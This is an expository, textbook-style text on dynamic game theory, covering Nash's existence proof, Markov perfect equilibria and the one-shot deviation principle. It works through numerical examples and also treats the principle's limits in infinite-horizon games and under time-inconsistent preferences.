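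Nash's proof adjusts an arbitrary profile of randomised strategies. Each action's probability is increased by the amount the player would gain by switching to that action for certain, with losses counted as zero. Each player's new numbers are then divided by one plus the total of that player's gains, so that they again sum to one. Small changes in the starting profile cause only small changes in the adjusted one, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some profile stays the same under the adjustment.

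A profile that the adjustment leaves unchanged must be an equilibrium. Each player uses at least one action whose payoff is no higher than the player's average payoff, so that action's gain is zero. The adjustment adds nothing to the action's probability and divides it by one plus the sum of the player's gains. The probability can stay the same only if that sum is zero, which means that no action would make the player better off.

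If both players start by restraining in period 3 of the shared-stock game, switching to taking gains 1, so the adjustment raises the probability of taking from 0 to (0 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Taking then yields 3, compared with an average of 2.5, so the next adjustment raises the probability to (0.5 + 0.5)/(1 + 0.5) = 2/3. If both players take for certain, the adjustment changes nothing. The theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but not that repeating the adjustment leads to one in every game.

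Applying Nash's theorem at one state after another shows that the dynamic game has a Markov perfect equilibrium. At date T there are finitely many one-stage games, each with finitely many actions, so each has an equilibrium. The equilibrium payoffs define the one-stage games at T − 1, which also have equilibria, and so on back to the first date. Applying the theorem once for each combination of state and date gives every player a complete Markov strategy. Since the computed values are the true payoffs from following these strategies, no player can gain at any date or history by changing only the current action. By the one-shot deviation principle, changing several actions is not profitable either, so the profile is a Markov perfect equilibrium. Adalat and colleagues write out this argument and apply it to their enlarged games, in which the state includes the automata and the number of moves.

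The players may need to randomise. Suppose an intruder tries one of two gates in each of two periods while a guard watches one of them. At an unwatched gate, the intruder gains 1 and the guard loses 1. At the watched gate, the guard catches the intruder and the game ends with no further payoffs. If the guard were sure to watch one gate, the intruder would choose the other, and the guard would then want to switch. In the only equilibrium of period 2, both players choose each gate with probability 1/2, so the intruder's expected payoff is 0.5. With δ = 0.9, an unwatched gate in period 1 is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45 to the intruder. Both players again choose each gate with probability 1/2, so the game is worth 0.725 to the intruder and −0.725 to the guard.

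The algorithm finds an equilibrium without randomisation if only one player has a real choice at each date and state, as in the entry game. That player can pick any action with the highest Q_i,t(s,a).

Nash also proved that every finite game has an equilibrium that respects its symmetries. If two players are interchangeable in every state, as in the shared-stock game, we can choose such an equilibrium at each step. If the players have equal values at t + 1, the one-stage game at t is symmetric, and a symmetric equilibrium gives them equal values at t. The dynamic game therefore has a Markov perfect equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. It may also have equilibria in which they use different strategies.

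Backward induction needs a last period to start from. In a game that never ends, one can instead start with arbitrary values, repeat the backward step many times, and use the latest strategies at every date. Shapley proved that this works in discounted two-player zero-sum games, but it can fail for general payoffs. Kearns and colleagues report a counterexample in which the calculation, however long it runs, keeps returning to strategies that are not even approximately an equilibrium of the endless game, whatever fixed rule is used to select equilibria. Their guarantee for finite games still holds, because each set of strategies is used only when a particular number of periods remain.

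### Testing a proposed profile

To test a Markov profile σ, we first calculate its values. Start from V_i,T+1(s) = g_i(s) and work backward with

V_i,t(s) = Σ_a σ_t(a | s) [r_i(s,a) + δ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s,a) V_i,t+1(s′)].

This recursion only averages over what the players would do under σ, without maximizing or solving a game. It works for every Markov profile, so values that satisfy it are not evidence that σ is an equilibrium.

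The best-reply condition is a separate requirement. For every player i, date t, state s and available action b_i,

V_i,t(s) ≥ Σ_a_-i σ_-i,t(a_-i | s) Q_i,t(s,(b_i,a_-i)).

The right-hand side is player i's payoff from choosing b_i now and returning to σ_i from the next period on. As before, randomised alternatives need no separate test. If σ_i randomises at (s,t), every action it plays with positive probability must give the same payoff, and no other action may give a higher one. Nash states this condition for static games.

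In a game without a last period, the same values appear on both sides of the evaluation equation, so Farina solves for them together as a system of linear equations. With a last period, this is unnecessary because the values on the right-hand side belong to the next date, and we have already computed them.

We can also ask how much player i could get by choosing freely at every remaining date while the others stick to σ_-i. Let B_i,t(s) be that amount, with B_i,T+1(s) = g_i(s). Then

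B_i,t(s) = max over b_i of Σ_a_-i σ_-i,t(a_-i | s) [r_i(s,(b_i,a_-i)) + δ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s,(b_i,a_-i)) B_i,t+1(s′)].

The best-reply condition uses V_i,t+1 for the future because the player returns to the proposed strategy, while this recursion uses B_i,t+1 because the player may keep deviating. Neither produces an equilibrium, because if we changed one player's strategy to a best reply, the others' strategies might no longer be best replies.

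A natural candidate in the shared-stock game is for both players to restrain whenever the stock is intact. With δ = 0.9, its values are 3 in period 3, 3 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.7 in period 2, and 3 + 0.9 × 5.7 = 8.13 in period 1. Taking yields 4 in any period and nothing afterwards, because it destroys the stock.

| Period | Value of always restraining | Payoff from taking now | Does restraint pass? | Most the player could get by choosing freely |
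|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 | No | 4 |
| 2 | 5.7 | 4 | Yes | 3 + 0.9 × 4 = 6.6 |
| 1 | 8.13 | 4 | Yes | 3 + 0.9 × 6.6 = 8.94 |

The candidate fails because a player can get 4 instead of 3 by taking in period 3. Discounted to period 1, that gain of 1 is worth 0.81, which raises the player's total payoff from 8.13 to 8.94. The profile isn't even a Nash equilibrium, because players who follow it are certain to reach period 3 with the stock intact. Both players would prefer this profile to the equilibrium found earlier, which gives them 7.32 each, but neither has a reason to follow it in the last period.

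Changing the candidate to "take" in period 3, where it failed, lowers the values in earlier periods, so the checks for those periods no longer count. With δ = 0.9, changing only period 3 is still enough to give the equilibrium found by backward induction. If δ = 0.4, always restraining is worth 3 in period 3, 4.2 in period 2 and 4.68 in period 1, and again it fails only in period 3. But after the change to period 3, restraint in period 2 is worth 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8, less than the 4 from taking. If we then change period 2 to "take", restraint in period 1 is also worth 3.8, so it fails too.

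## Why it is enough to check one period at a time

The best-reply condition ensures that a player can't gain by changing one action and then returning to the proposed strategy. Subgame perfection must also rule out gains from changing actions at many dates. The best-reply condition is not obviously enough for this, because two changes that don't help on their own can raise a player's payoff when made together.

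Suppose a single player can invest in period 1 at a cost of 1, and can harvest a payoff of 3 in period 2 only after investing. With δ = 0.9, investing and then harvesting is worth −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7, while doing nothing is worth 0. The strategy "never invest, never harvest" still passes the one-shot check in every state it reaches, because investing without harvesting loses 1, and without an investment there is nothing to harvest. The table adds the one state the strategy never reaches, which is period 2 after an investment.

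| Period and state | Proposed action | Payoff from it | Payoff from changing only this action | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Don't invest | 0 | −1 | Yes |
| 2, no investment | No choice to make | 0 | None available | Yes |
| 2, after an investment | Don't harvest | 0 | 3 | No |

After an investment, a player who harvests gets 3 instead of 0, so the strategy fails there. By the one-shot deviation principle, in every game with a last period, a player who can gain by changing any number of actions can also gain by changing just one action at some history. That history may be one that the strategy avoids.

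### The principle and its easy half

Let σ be any strategy profile, Markov or not, in a finite-horizon game with observed actions. A one-shot deviation by player i at history h_t is a strategy τ_i that behaves differently from σ_i at h_t and agrees with σ_i at every later history. According to the principle, as Ozdaglar (2010), in *Extensive Form Games*, presents it, σ is a subgame perfect equilibrium if and only if

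U_i(σ | h_t) ≥ U_i(τ_i, σ_-i | h_t)

for every player i, every date t, every history h_t and every one-shot deviation τ_i at h_t. The same inequality defines subgame perfection, except that there τ_i can be any strategy at all.

If σ is subgame perfect, then no one-shot deviation is profitable at any history, because a one-shot deviation is itself a strategy.

If σ is Markov, the payoffs being compared depend on the history only through the state it ends in, so it is enough to check the best-reply condition once for each player, date and state. A profile that is not Markov needs a check at every history.

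### First proof: undo the last change

For the other direction, suppose that σ passes every one-shot check but that player i has a strategy τ_i that does better than σ_i from some history h_t onward. The game has finitely many periods, so there is a last period k in which τ_i differs from σ_i at some history following h_t.

τ_i and σ_i agree from period k + 1 on, so following τ_i at any period-k history is either a one-shot deviation from σ_i or no deviation at all. Since no one-shot deviation from σ is profitable, player i would do at least as well by returning to σ_i there. Let τ′_i be the strategy that follows τ_i before period k and σ_i from period k on. Play before period k is the same under τ_i and τ′_i, so player i collects the same payoffs up to that point and reaches each period-k history with the same probability. Because τ′_i does at least as well from period k on, it is at least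 as good as τ_i overall and therefore still better than σ_i.

The strategies τ′_i and σ_i last differ in period k − 1 or earlier. We can repeat the step, moving the last difference back each time, until they differ only at h_t. This gives a one-shot deviation that does better than σ_i, which contradicts the assumption that σ has no profitable one-shot deviations.

Ray, in *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle*, gives this argument for a single decision-maker and identifies the property of payoffs it depends on. If one path through the game is at least as good as another, it must still be at least as good when we cut off the beginning they share. Discounted sums have this property because the shared beginning adds the same amount to both paths' payoffs, and discounting multiplies the rest of each payoff by the same positive number.

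The proof works even with infinitely many actions, as long as there is a last change to undo. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger (2015), in *Does Backwards Induction Imply Subgame Perfection?*, prove that in games where players move one at a time and see all earlier moves, the one-shot deviation principle holds whenever each player's last decision can be identified. That includes every such game with a finite horizon, whatever the size of the action sets.

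We can also keep track of how much each step changes the payoff. Let G_i,k(h_k) be what player i gains at h_k by following τ_i for that period only and then returning to σ_i. Adding up the steps gives

U_i(τ_i, σ_-i | h_t) − U_i(σ | h_t) = Σ_k δ^(k−t) E[G_i,k(h_k)],

where k runs from t to T and the expectation is over the histories that arise when player i uses τ_i. The total gain from a deviation is the discounted sum of its one-shot gains. In the investment example, investing alone gains −1 and harvesting after an investment gains 3, so the total is −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7. If the total is positive, at least one of the terms must be positive too, and it belongs to a history that the deviation reaches. That history may be one that σ never reaches.

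### Second proof: work with the values

The second proof uses the recursion for V_i,t(s). Let W_i,t(s,b_i) be player i's payoff from choosing b_i in state s at date t and returning to σ_i afterwards, which is the right-hand side of the best-reply condition.

V_i,t(s) is an average of these payoffs, weighted by the probabilities that σ_i gives to the actions. An average can't be larger than the largest number in it, and the best-reply condition requires V_i,t(s) to be at least as large as every W_i,t(s,b_i). So σ_i passes the check at date t and state s exactly when

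V_i,t(s) = max over b_i of W_i,t(s,b_i).

Suppose W_i,t(s,b_i) ≤ V_i,t(s) for every action b_i at every date and state. Then no strategy τ_i gives player i more than V_i,t(s) from a history h_t that ends in s. We prove this by backward induction. After period T, player i receives g_i(s) whatever the strategy, so the claim is true there. Now suppose it is true at t + 1. If player i chooses b_i at h_t, they can get at most V_i,t+1(s′) from the next period on in each state s′, so choosing b_i is worth at most W_i,t(s,b_i), which is at most V_i,t(s) by assumption. If τ_i randomises at h_t, its payoff is an average of numbers no larger than V_i,t(s). The claim is therefore true at t and, by induction, at every period back to the first.

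Player i gets V_i,t(s) by following σ_i, so this is the best that player i can do against σ_-i. In the notation of the previous section, V_i,t(s) = B_i,t(s). This equality failed in the shared-stock game when both players always restrained.

*Sequential Games*, part of a textbook by Battigalli, Catonini and De Vito, divides this argument in two by distinguishing three properties of a player's strategy when the others' behaviour is fixed:

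- A strategy is one-step optimal if no single change helps when the player's later actions stay as planned.
- It is folding-back optimal if every action is best when the player will act in the best possible way from the next period on.
- It is sequentially optimal if, after every history, no other plan for the rest of the game does better.

The textbook first proves that one-step optimality is equivalent to folding-back optimality, then that folding-back optimality is equivalent to sequential optimality, which together give the one-shot deviation principle. The same strategies pass the one-step and folding-back tests overall, but the two tests can give different results in a single period. In period 1 of the investment example, investing is worth −1 under the one-step test, because the player doesn't plan to harvest, and 1.7 under folding back. "Never invest, never harvest" fails both tests,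 but it fails the one-step test only in period 2.

Battigalli (2026), in *Rational Planning in Multistage Games*, treats folding-back optimality as the basic meaning of rational planning and calls it "a kind of 'intra-personal equilibrium'". A player who can predict their own later choices takes them as given, much as if another person would make them. A folding-back optimal plan is also sequentially optimal when the player's preferences are consistent over time, as they are with expected discounted payoffs.

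The textbook also shows that if two strategies are both folding-back optimal, so is any strategy that takes its action from one of them at some histories and from the other elsewhere. A player who is indifferent at several states can therefore break each tie separately, as long as the others' strategies stay fixed. In an equilibrium, however, how one player breaks a tie can matter to the others. When δ = 1/2 in the shared-stock game, each player is indifferent between restraining and taking in period 2 if the other restrains. If one player breaks the tie by taking, the other gets 1 from restraining and 2 from taking, so restraining is no longer a best reply.

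### Why memory and randomisation do not help a deviator

When the other players use fixed Markov strategies, player i faces a problem with only one decision-maker. The others' actions matter only through their probabilities, which we can average out of the payoffs and the transitions:

r̄_i,t(s,b_i) = Σ_a_-i σ_-i,t(a_-i | s) r_i(s,(b_i,a_-i)),

P̄_i,t(s′ | s,b_i) = Σ_a_-i σ_-i,t(a_-i | s) P(s′ | s,(b_i,a_-i)).

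This is a Markov decision process, a problem in which one person repeatedly observes a state, chooses an action, receives a payoff and moves to a new state at random. The averaged payoffs and probabilities can vary from period to period because the other players' strategies can.

Suppose the other player in the shared-stock game restrains with probability p in period 2. Restraining then gives a payoff of 1 + 2p now and preserves the stock with probability p. Taking gives 2 + 2p now and destroys the stock. An intact stock is worth 2 in period 3, so with δ = 0.9, restraint is better if 1.8p > 1, or p > 5/9. The calculation would be the same if p were the probability of a chance event instead of another player's choice.

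The value proof already showed that no history-dependent strategy can do better than V_i,t(s). Derman and Strauch (1966) prove a stronger result in *A Note on Memoryless Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes*. For any history-dependent rule, randomised or not, there is a rule using only the date and the current state that gives each state-action pair the same probability at each date as the original rule does. Total payoffs are sums of the payoffs at each date, so the two rules also have the same expected payoff.

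At each date and state, Derman and Strauch's new rule chooses each action with the same probability as the original rule, averaged over the histories that lead to that state. If both rules give the same probabilities for states and actions at one date, they also do so for states at the next date, because the next state depends only on the current state and action. The new rule matches the original's action probabilities in each of those states, so the probabilities for states and actions are again the same, and the argument repeats for the following date.

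For example, suppose that in the two-period contribution project each player contributes with probability 1/2 in period 1, and that when the total is 1, player 1 contributes in period 2 only if player 2 contributed the first unit. The two histories with a total of 1 are equally likely, so player 1 contributes in that state half the time. If player 1 instead flipped a fair coin in that state, the probabilities and the expected payoff would be the same.

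The coin isn't needed either. If player 2 contributes with probability p when the total is 1, then in period 2 player 1 gets 5p − 2 from contributing, 0 from not contributing, and the average of the two from using the coin. Always contributing is at least as good as the coin if p ≥ 2/5, and never contributing is at least as good if p ≤ 2/5.

The replacement preserves probabilities within each date but not the connections between dates. Under the original rule, player 1 never pays for a second unit after paying for the first unit alone, but with the coin this can happen. If the payoffs included a penalty for paying twice, the two rules would no longer be equally good. The state would then have to record who had paid, as it did with past events when a player's goal concerned the whole path.

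Blackwell had asked a similar question in a 1964 paper (abstract reprinted in Celebratio Mathematica). Someone observes x and y and then chooses an action, but their income depends only on y and the action. Blackwell shows that letting the choice depend on x sometimes helps, but not if x and y come from a known probability distribution. In our setting, y is the current state, x is the rest of the history, and the opponents' fixed strategies help supply the known distribution.

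All this depends on the opponents' strategies being Markov. If they are not, the one-shot deviation principle still applies, but the state of the decision process must include the relevant history.

### Why unreached histories need checks

Like "out, fight" in the entry game, "never invest, never harvest" fails a one-shot check only at a point that play doesn't reach. "Out, fight" is still a Nash equilibrium, because the incumbent can't bring about entry on its own. But in the investment example one player controls both choices and can gain 1.7 from the start by changing both, so "never invest, never harvest" isn't a Nash equilibrium. A strategy can therefore pass every one-shot check along the path of play without being a Nash equilibrium.

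A theorem in *Sequential Games* confirms that comparing complete plans along that path is enough to establish a Nash equilibrium. We can limit the check to histories on that path or to deviations that make a single change, but we can't combine the two restrictions.

The same difficulty arises with an active opponent, as a modified version of one of the textbook's examples shows. Bob first decides whether to burn 2 dollars in front of Ann. Then Ann chooses U or D and, at the same time, Bob chooses L or R. Bob gets 4 if they play D and R, 1 if they play U and L, and 0 otherwise, minus any money he burned. He expects Ann to play D with probability 1/4 if he doesn't burn the money and 3/4 if he does.

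Suppose Bob plans not to burn the money and to play R, but to play L if he has burned it. This plan is worth 4 × 1/4 = 1. Burning the 2 dollars and playing R is also worth 4 × 3/4 − 2 = 1, so planning to play L after burning loses him nothing. If he can burn only 1 dollar, burning it and playing R is worth 2, which is better than his plan. But a one-shot check of the first decision compares his plan with burning the dollar and then playing L, which is worth only 1/4 − 1 = −0.75, so the plan passes. It also passes the check on R when he hasn't burned the dollar, because L would give him only 0.75. Only a check of his choice after burning shows that he should play R there.

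For the same reason, we can't verify an equilibrium by simulating play and testing only the states that come up. The profile may fail the test at a state it avoids, and it may avoid that state only because of what the players plan to do there. At a given date, we can skip only states that no sequence of available actions and random events could produce by then. In the contribution project, for example, the total can't be 3 at the start of period 2.

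### From dynamic programming to games

Ray credits the principle to Blackwell's 1965 paper on discounted dynamic programming, the study of problems in which one person makes a series of decisions. Blackwell was building on earlier work, and he writes in the abstract of his 1962 paper "Discrete dynamic programming" that Howard had already solved the discounted problem with finitely many states and actions in a 1960 book.

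The principle carries over to games because, when the opponents' strategies are fixed, each player faces the kind of problem Blackwell studied. Ozdaglar calls the version for games "essentially the principle of optimality of dynamic programming". Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger point out that the principle also makes backward induction work in finite games.

### Correct values and best replies

Verifying an equilibrium requires checking that the strategies are best replies and that the values used to test them are correct. The usual dynamic programming equation combines these two requirements, but Streufert (2023) separates them in *Dynamic Programming for Pure-Strategy Subgame Perfection in an Arbitrary Game*.

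Suppose a computer program checks the strategy "don't invest, but harvest if there has been an investment" and has mistakenly stored a value of 0 for the state after an investment. In period 2, harvesting pays 3 and not harvesting pays 0, so the strategy passes. In period 1, investing appears to be worth −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1, so not investing also passes. Every action is a best reply given the stored values, yet the player could gain 1.7 by investing. Recalculating the value after an investment gives 3, which reveals the mistake.

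Streufert calls a value function persistent if the value at each point equals the value at the next point that the strategies lead to, or the final payoff if the game ends first. A value function is authentic if each value equals the payoff that the players get by following the strategies. With a finite horizon the two are equivalent, so it is enough to check the values one step at a time. Streufert also requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium at each step, given those values. In a finite-horizon game, this requirement and persistence are together equivalent to subgame perfection. If the game can go on forever, the equivalence needs further conditions on payoffs in the distant future.

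Streufert's results also cover games in which some actions remain hidden for a while. In these games, a new subgame doesn't begin at every move, so we can't always assign a value to each move and work backward one move at a time. Streufert instead divides the game into pieces, each of which runs from the start of a subgame until the next subgame begins or the game ends. Each piece's starting point has a value, and each piece becomes a smaller game that uses the values of the pieces that follow it.

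The main example is based on the fable of the boy who cried wolf. Each day, a wolf decides whether to attack a child. If it attacks, the child cries out; if it doesn't, the child can cry out anyway or keep quiet. The townspeople hear a cry but can't tell whether it is genuine, and must decide whether to come. Their best choice depends on how likely the cry is to be genuine, which depends on what the wolf and the child do. We therefore can't solve their decision separately and must treat the whole day as one piece. An attack ends the game; otherwise, a new piece begins the next morning.

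Streufert tests the profile in which the wolf never attacks, the child always cries and the town never comes. With a discount factor of 0.1, this gives the wolf 0.5, the child 0.2 and the town 0.4 each day. The wolf would do just as well by attacking, since nobody would come, and the child would do just as well by keeping quiet. The town would get 0.2 instead of 0.4 on a day when it answered a false cry. No one gains by deviating for a day, so the profile is subgame perfect. Although the game has no last day, discounting makes distant payoffs small enough that checking one-day deviations is still sufficient.

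Within a piece, we have to let a player change several actions together. Suppose that in the investment example another player makes a hidden move before period 1 and reveals it only after period 2. No subgame then begins after the investment, so the investment and the harvest belong to the same piece. From the start of that piece, planning only to harvest gains nothing, investing without harvesting loses 1, and doing both gains 1.7. In the model used here, everyone observes all past actions at the start of each period, so every period begins a new subgame. Each piece is then a one-stage game, and a deviation within one piece is a one-shot deviation.

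How much this division helps depends on the number of subgames. Streufert gives poker as an example of a game with only one subgame, the game itself, so dividing it saves no work. Streufert's results also don't cover randomised strategies or chance events, while the value proof above covers both in games with observed actions.

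## Conditions to check before relying on one-period deviations

The one-shot deviation principle requires four conditions. First, every deviation must have a last change that can be undone, or payoffs must make very late changes unimportant. Second, each player must rank future plans the same way at every date. Third, players must remember their own earlier moves. Fourth, only one player deviates at a time. The first three hold in the finite-horizon model used so far, and the fourth is part of the definition of equilibrium. In other settings any of them can fail, and a profile can then pass every one-shot check even though someone could do better.

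### Games with no last decision

Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger's "infinite centipede" is an infinite-horizon game in which the one-shot check fails. Player 1 moves on odd turns and player 2 on even turns, and whoever moves can stop the game or continue. If the game stops at turn w, both players get −1/w when w is odd and 1/w when w is even. If nobody ever stops, both get 1.

Suppose player 1 always continues and player 2 always stops. The game then ends at turn 2 and each player gets 1/2.

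| Who moves | Payoff from following the profile | Payoff from changing only this move |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1, at odd turn w | 1/(w + 1) | −1/w |
| Player 2, at even turn w | 1/w | 1/(w + 2) |

No single change helps, and neither does any finite number of changes. If player 2 continues k times before stopping, the payoff falls from 1/w to 1/(w + 2k). But if player 2 never stops, both players get 1, so the profile isn't even a Nash equilibrium. The earlier proof doesn't apply here because it began with a deviation's last change, and a deviation that never stops doesn't have one.

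The same thing can happen with one player. In an example from *More On Extensive Form Games*, a set of lecture slides, the player chooses a or b in every period and gets 1 for choosing a infinitely often and 0 otherwise. No one-period deviation from "always choose b" improves the payoff, because any finite number of a's still gives 0.

In both examples, the payoff jumps upward at the end of an infinite path. As player 2 stops later and later, the payoff 1/w shrinks toward 0, but never stopping pays 1. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger prove that the one-shot check is sufficient if preferences are lower semicontinuous, which rules out such jumps. For payoffs, this means that if a sequence of paths follows an infinite path for longer and longer before leaving it, the infinite path must pay no more than the limit of their payoffs. A profitable deviation with infinitely many changes then stays profitable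 when we cut it off late enough. The shortened deviation has finitely many changes, so the earlier proof applies.

Downward jumps in payoff do not invalidate the one-period deviation check. If the payoff from never stopping in the centipede game were 0 or less, the profile would be subgame perfect. If it were even 0.01, player 2 would gain by never stopping from turn 102 on, where the payoff from stopping is less than 0.01.

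Lower semicontinuity makes the check reliable, but it doesn't guarantee that some strategy will pass it. Suppose a single player gets a payoff of 1 − 1/2^t by stopping in period t and 0 by never stopping. Stopping one period later always gives a higher payoff, but never stopping is not optimal either, so no strategy is optimal and every strategy fails the check at some point.

Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger's theorem covers games without chance events in which players move one at a time, see all earlier moves and don't randomise. It requires no condition on payoffs if each player moves only finitely often along every path, as in any finite-horizon game. For example, a firm that chooses its output after seeing another firm's needs a plan for each of infinitely many possible outputs, but it moves only once. Payoff conditions are also unnecessary in some infinite-horizon games, such as one in which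 each of infinitely many generations makes a single decision.

### Why bounded discounted payoffs are safe

Suppose that no payoff in any period is larger than M or smaller than −M, and that δ is less than 1. If two paths agree for the first K periods, their total payoffs differ by at most

2Mδ^K/(1 − δ).

With M = 1 and δ = 0.9, this is 20 at the start and about 0.0005 after 100 periods. A game is continuous at infinity if we can make the difference as small as we like by choosing K large enough. Fudenberg and Levine introduced this condition in 1983.

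Under this condition, the one-shot deviation principle also holds in infinite-horizon games, including those with simultaneous moves. Suppose a deviation gains 2ε. The player can follow it until later play can change the total payoff by at most ε, then return to the original strategy. This shortened deviation still gains at least ε, and there is a last period in which it differs from the original strategy, so the finite-horizon argument shows that a profitable one-shot deviation exists.

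Discounting doesn't guarantee continuity at infinity if payoffs grow as fast as the discount factor shrinks them. The condition also fails in many games where each player's payoff is the long-run average of their rewards, because the rewards in any finite number of periods don't affect that average.

Continuity at infinity rules out both upward and downward jumps, which is more than the check requires. Streufert separates the two requirements for games that may include hidden actions. Lower-convergence means that the amount a player could still lose if play left a path shrinks to zero along that path. Upper-convergence is the same condition for gains. Lower-convergence is enough for a check that changes one player's actions within one piece of the game, but we need both conditions to confirm stored values by comparing each with the next.

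Suppose a single player can stop at any time for a payoff of 1 and gets 0 by never stopping. A program tests the strategy "always continue" using a stored value of 1 at every date. The strategy passes even though its true payoff is 0, because each stored value equals the next and continuing appears as good as stopping. In a game with a last period, this error can't occur, because the terminal payoff fixes the last value and the recursion then fixes the others.

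### From long finite games to endless ones

Continuity at infinity also lets us construct equilibria of an infinite-horizon game as limits of finite-horizon equilibria. In the equilibrium found earlier for the shared-stock game with δ = 0.9, the players restrain until the last period. At any fixed date, they restrain once the game is long enough, so the limiting strategy is to restrain whenever the stock is intact. In the infinite-horizon game, this strategy yields 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, while taking yields 4 and destroys the stock. The limit therefore passes the one-shot check and is a Markov perfect equilibrium.

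The strategies may not converge as T grows, but with finitely many states and actions, we can pick a sequence of increasing horizons along which the action probabilities converge at every date and state. Continuity at infinity makes the continuation values converge as well. The best-reply conditions hold for each horizon, so they also hold in the limit. By the one-shot deviation principle, the limit strategies are then an equilibrium of the infinite-horizon game. *Dynamic Games with Almost Perfect Information* (2015) also uses continuity at infinity to extend finite-horizon arguments to infinite-horizon games with simultaneous moves.

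The limiting strategies may depend on the date even if the infinite-horizon game is the same in every period. The construction is therefore consistent with the counterexample from Kearns and colleagues, whose calculation uses the most recently computed strategies at every date.

An endless game can also have equilibria that aren't limits of finite-game equilibria. If the stock can't be destroyed, both players take in every period of every finite game, so the limit is to take forever, which is worth 20. In the endless game, the players can also restrain until someone takes and then take forever. Restraining is worth 30 and taking is worth 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22, so this profile is subgame perfect, though not Markov. It isn't an equilibrium of a 50-period game, but the most a player could gain there by deviating, discounted to period 1, is 0.9^49, or about 0.006.

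### Equilibria that resist only finite deviations

Computer scientists often study infinite-horizon games in which payoffs depend on long-run behaviour, so continuity at infinity fails. In *Weak Subgame Perfect Equilibria and their Application to Quantitative Reachability*, Brihaye, Bruyère and colleagues (2015) call a profile a weak subgame perfect equilibrium if no player can gain, after any history, by a deviation with finitely many changes. They call a profile a very weak subgame perfect equilibrium if no one-shot deviation is profitable. They use the last-change argument to show that the two definitions are equivalent in the turn-based games they study. With lower semicontinuous payoffs or a finite game tree, both are equivalent to subgame perfection.

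Brihaye and colleagues give an example that has a weak subgame perfect equilibrium but no subgame perfect one. Two players take turns, starting with player 1, and each can end the game or pass. Their example uses costs; the payoffs below keep the same rankings.

| Outcome | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 ends the game | 1 | 0 |
| Player 2 ends the game | 2 | 1 |
| Nobody ever ends it | 0 | 2 |

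Suppose player 1 always passes and player 2 always ends the game. If player 2 passes a finite number of times, this only delays the outcome, so the profile is a weak subgame perfect equilibrium. It isn't subgame perfect, because player 2 can get 2 instead of 1 by passing forever.

No other pure-strategy profile is subgame perfect either. If player 1 planned to end the game at only finitely many turns, player 2 would pass forever after the last of them, and player 1 would then want to end the game. So player 1 must plan to end it at infinitely many turns. But just before each of these turns, player 2 would rather end the game and get 1 than pass and get 0. Player 1 would therefore do better to pass at every earlier turn, including those where player 1 planned to end the game.

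Brice (2026), in *The Weak Negotiation Function*, gives a way to find the outcomes of weak equilibria. It starts with no minimum acceptable payoffs, then updates each player's minimum at each of their positions in rounds. The new minimum is the most the player can secure by choosing the next position, if play then follows whichever path is worst for them among those that meet everyone's current minimums. The calculation only has to consider one-shot deviations, so it is simpler than the corresponding one for subgame perfection.

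In the example, each player can secure 1 by ending the game, so both minimums become 1. This rules out play that never ends and play in which player 1 ends the game after player 2 has passed. Once player 1 passes, the only remaining possibility is that player 2 eventually ends the game, so player 1's minimum rises to 2. Nothing changes after that, so the weak equilibrium outcomes are those in which player 2 ends the game, at any turn.

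Brice uses this method to give a shorter proof that every game with long-run average payoffs has a weak subgame perfect equilibrium. Deciding whether such an equilibrium exists with each player's payoff in a specified range is NP-complete. It is unknown whether these games always have approximate subgame perfect equilibria when players can randomise, but the game in the example does. If player 1 ends the game with a tiny probability at each turn and player 2 passes forever, player 2 is almost certain to end up with 0.

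### Preferences that change over time

People often give extra weight to the present. Suppose someone counts their current payoff in full but halves all later payoffs, whatever the date. A project costs 0.5 in period 1 and 3 in period 2, and pays 5 in period 3 if both costs have been paid.

| Decision | Payoff as judged at that date |
|---|---|
| Period 2: finish the project | −3 + 5/2 = −0.5 |
| Period 1: start, knowing it won't be finished | −0.5 |
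| Period 1: start and commit to finishing | −0.5 + (−3 + 5)/2 = 0.5 |

"Never invest" has a payoff of 0 and passes both one-shot checks, because finishing in period 2 is worth −0.5 and starting a project in period 1 that won't be finished is also worth −0.5. Yet in period 1 the person would gain 0.5 by committing to both payments.

The proof fails when we undo the last change. In period 2 the person prefers not to finish, but in period 1 finishing adds (−3 + 5)/2 = 1 to the value of starting, so undoing that change makes the plan worse. This can't happen with ordinary discounting, because the value of finishing as seen from period 1 is δ times its value in period 2, which has the same sign.

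He and Zhou (2021), in *Who Are I*, follow work by Strotz in the 1950s and describe three types of people in this position. In our example, someone who can commit incurs both costs. A naive person starts the project expecting to finish it, then abandons it and loses 0.5. A sophisticated person who can't commit foresees this and never starts. He and Zhou call the sophisticated person's plan an intra-personal equilibrium. Their definition amounts to a one-shot check that each action is best given that the person will follow the plan later.

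When the proof fails, a common response is to treat the person at each date as a separate player, as *Here, there and everywhere* (2026) does. Each self then acts at only one date, so no player can deviate at several dates, and subgame perfection requires only that the strategies pass the one-shot check. This makes the principle hold, but only by weakening the definition of equilibrium. "Never invest" is an equilibrium between two selves who can't bind each other, since neither can gain by acting alone, but the first self would still give up as much as 0.5 to bind the second.

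In continuous time, changing an action for a single instant affects neither the state nor the payoff, so every strategy would pass a literal one-shot check. He and Zhou therefore let each self control a short interval and require that the gain per unit of time not be positive as the interval shrinks to zero.

Even when each self is a separate player, backward induction can fail if the choices are continuous. *More On Extensive Form Games* presents an example by Peleg and Yaari in which four selves eat a cake one after another. When exactly 3 units remain, the second self is indifferent between eating 1 unit and eating all 3. For the first self to have a best choice, the second must then eat 1 unit if the whole cake was larger than 11 units, but all 3 if it was between 3 and 11. A strategy that depends only on how much cake is left can't meet both requirements.

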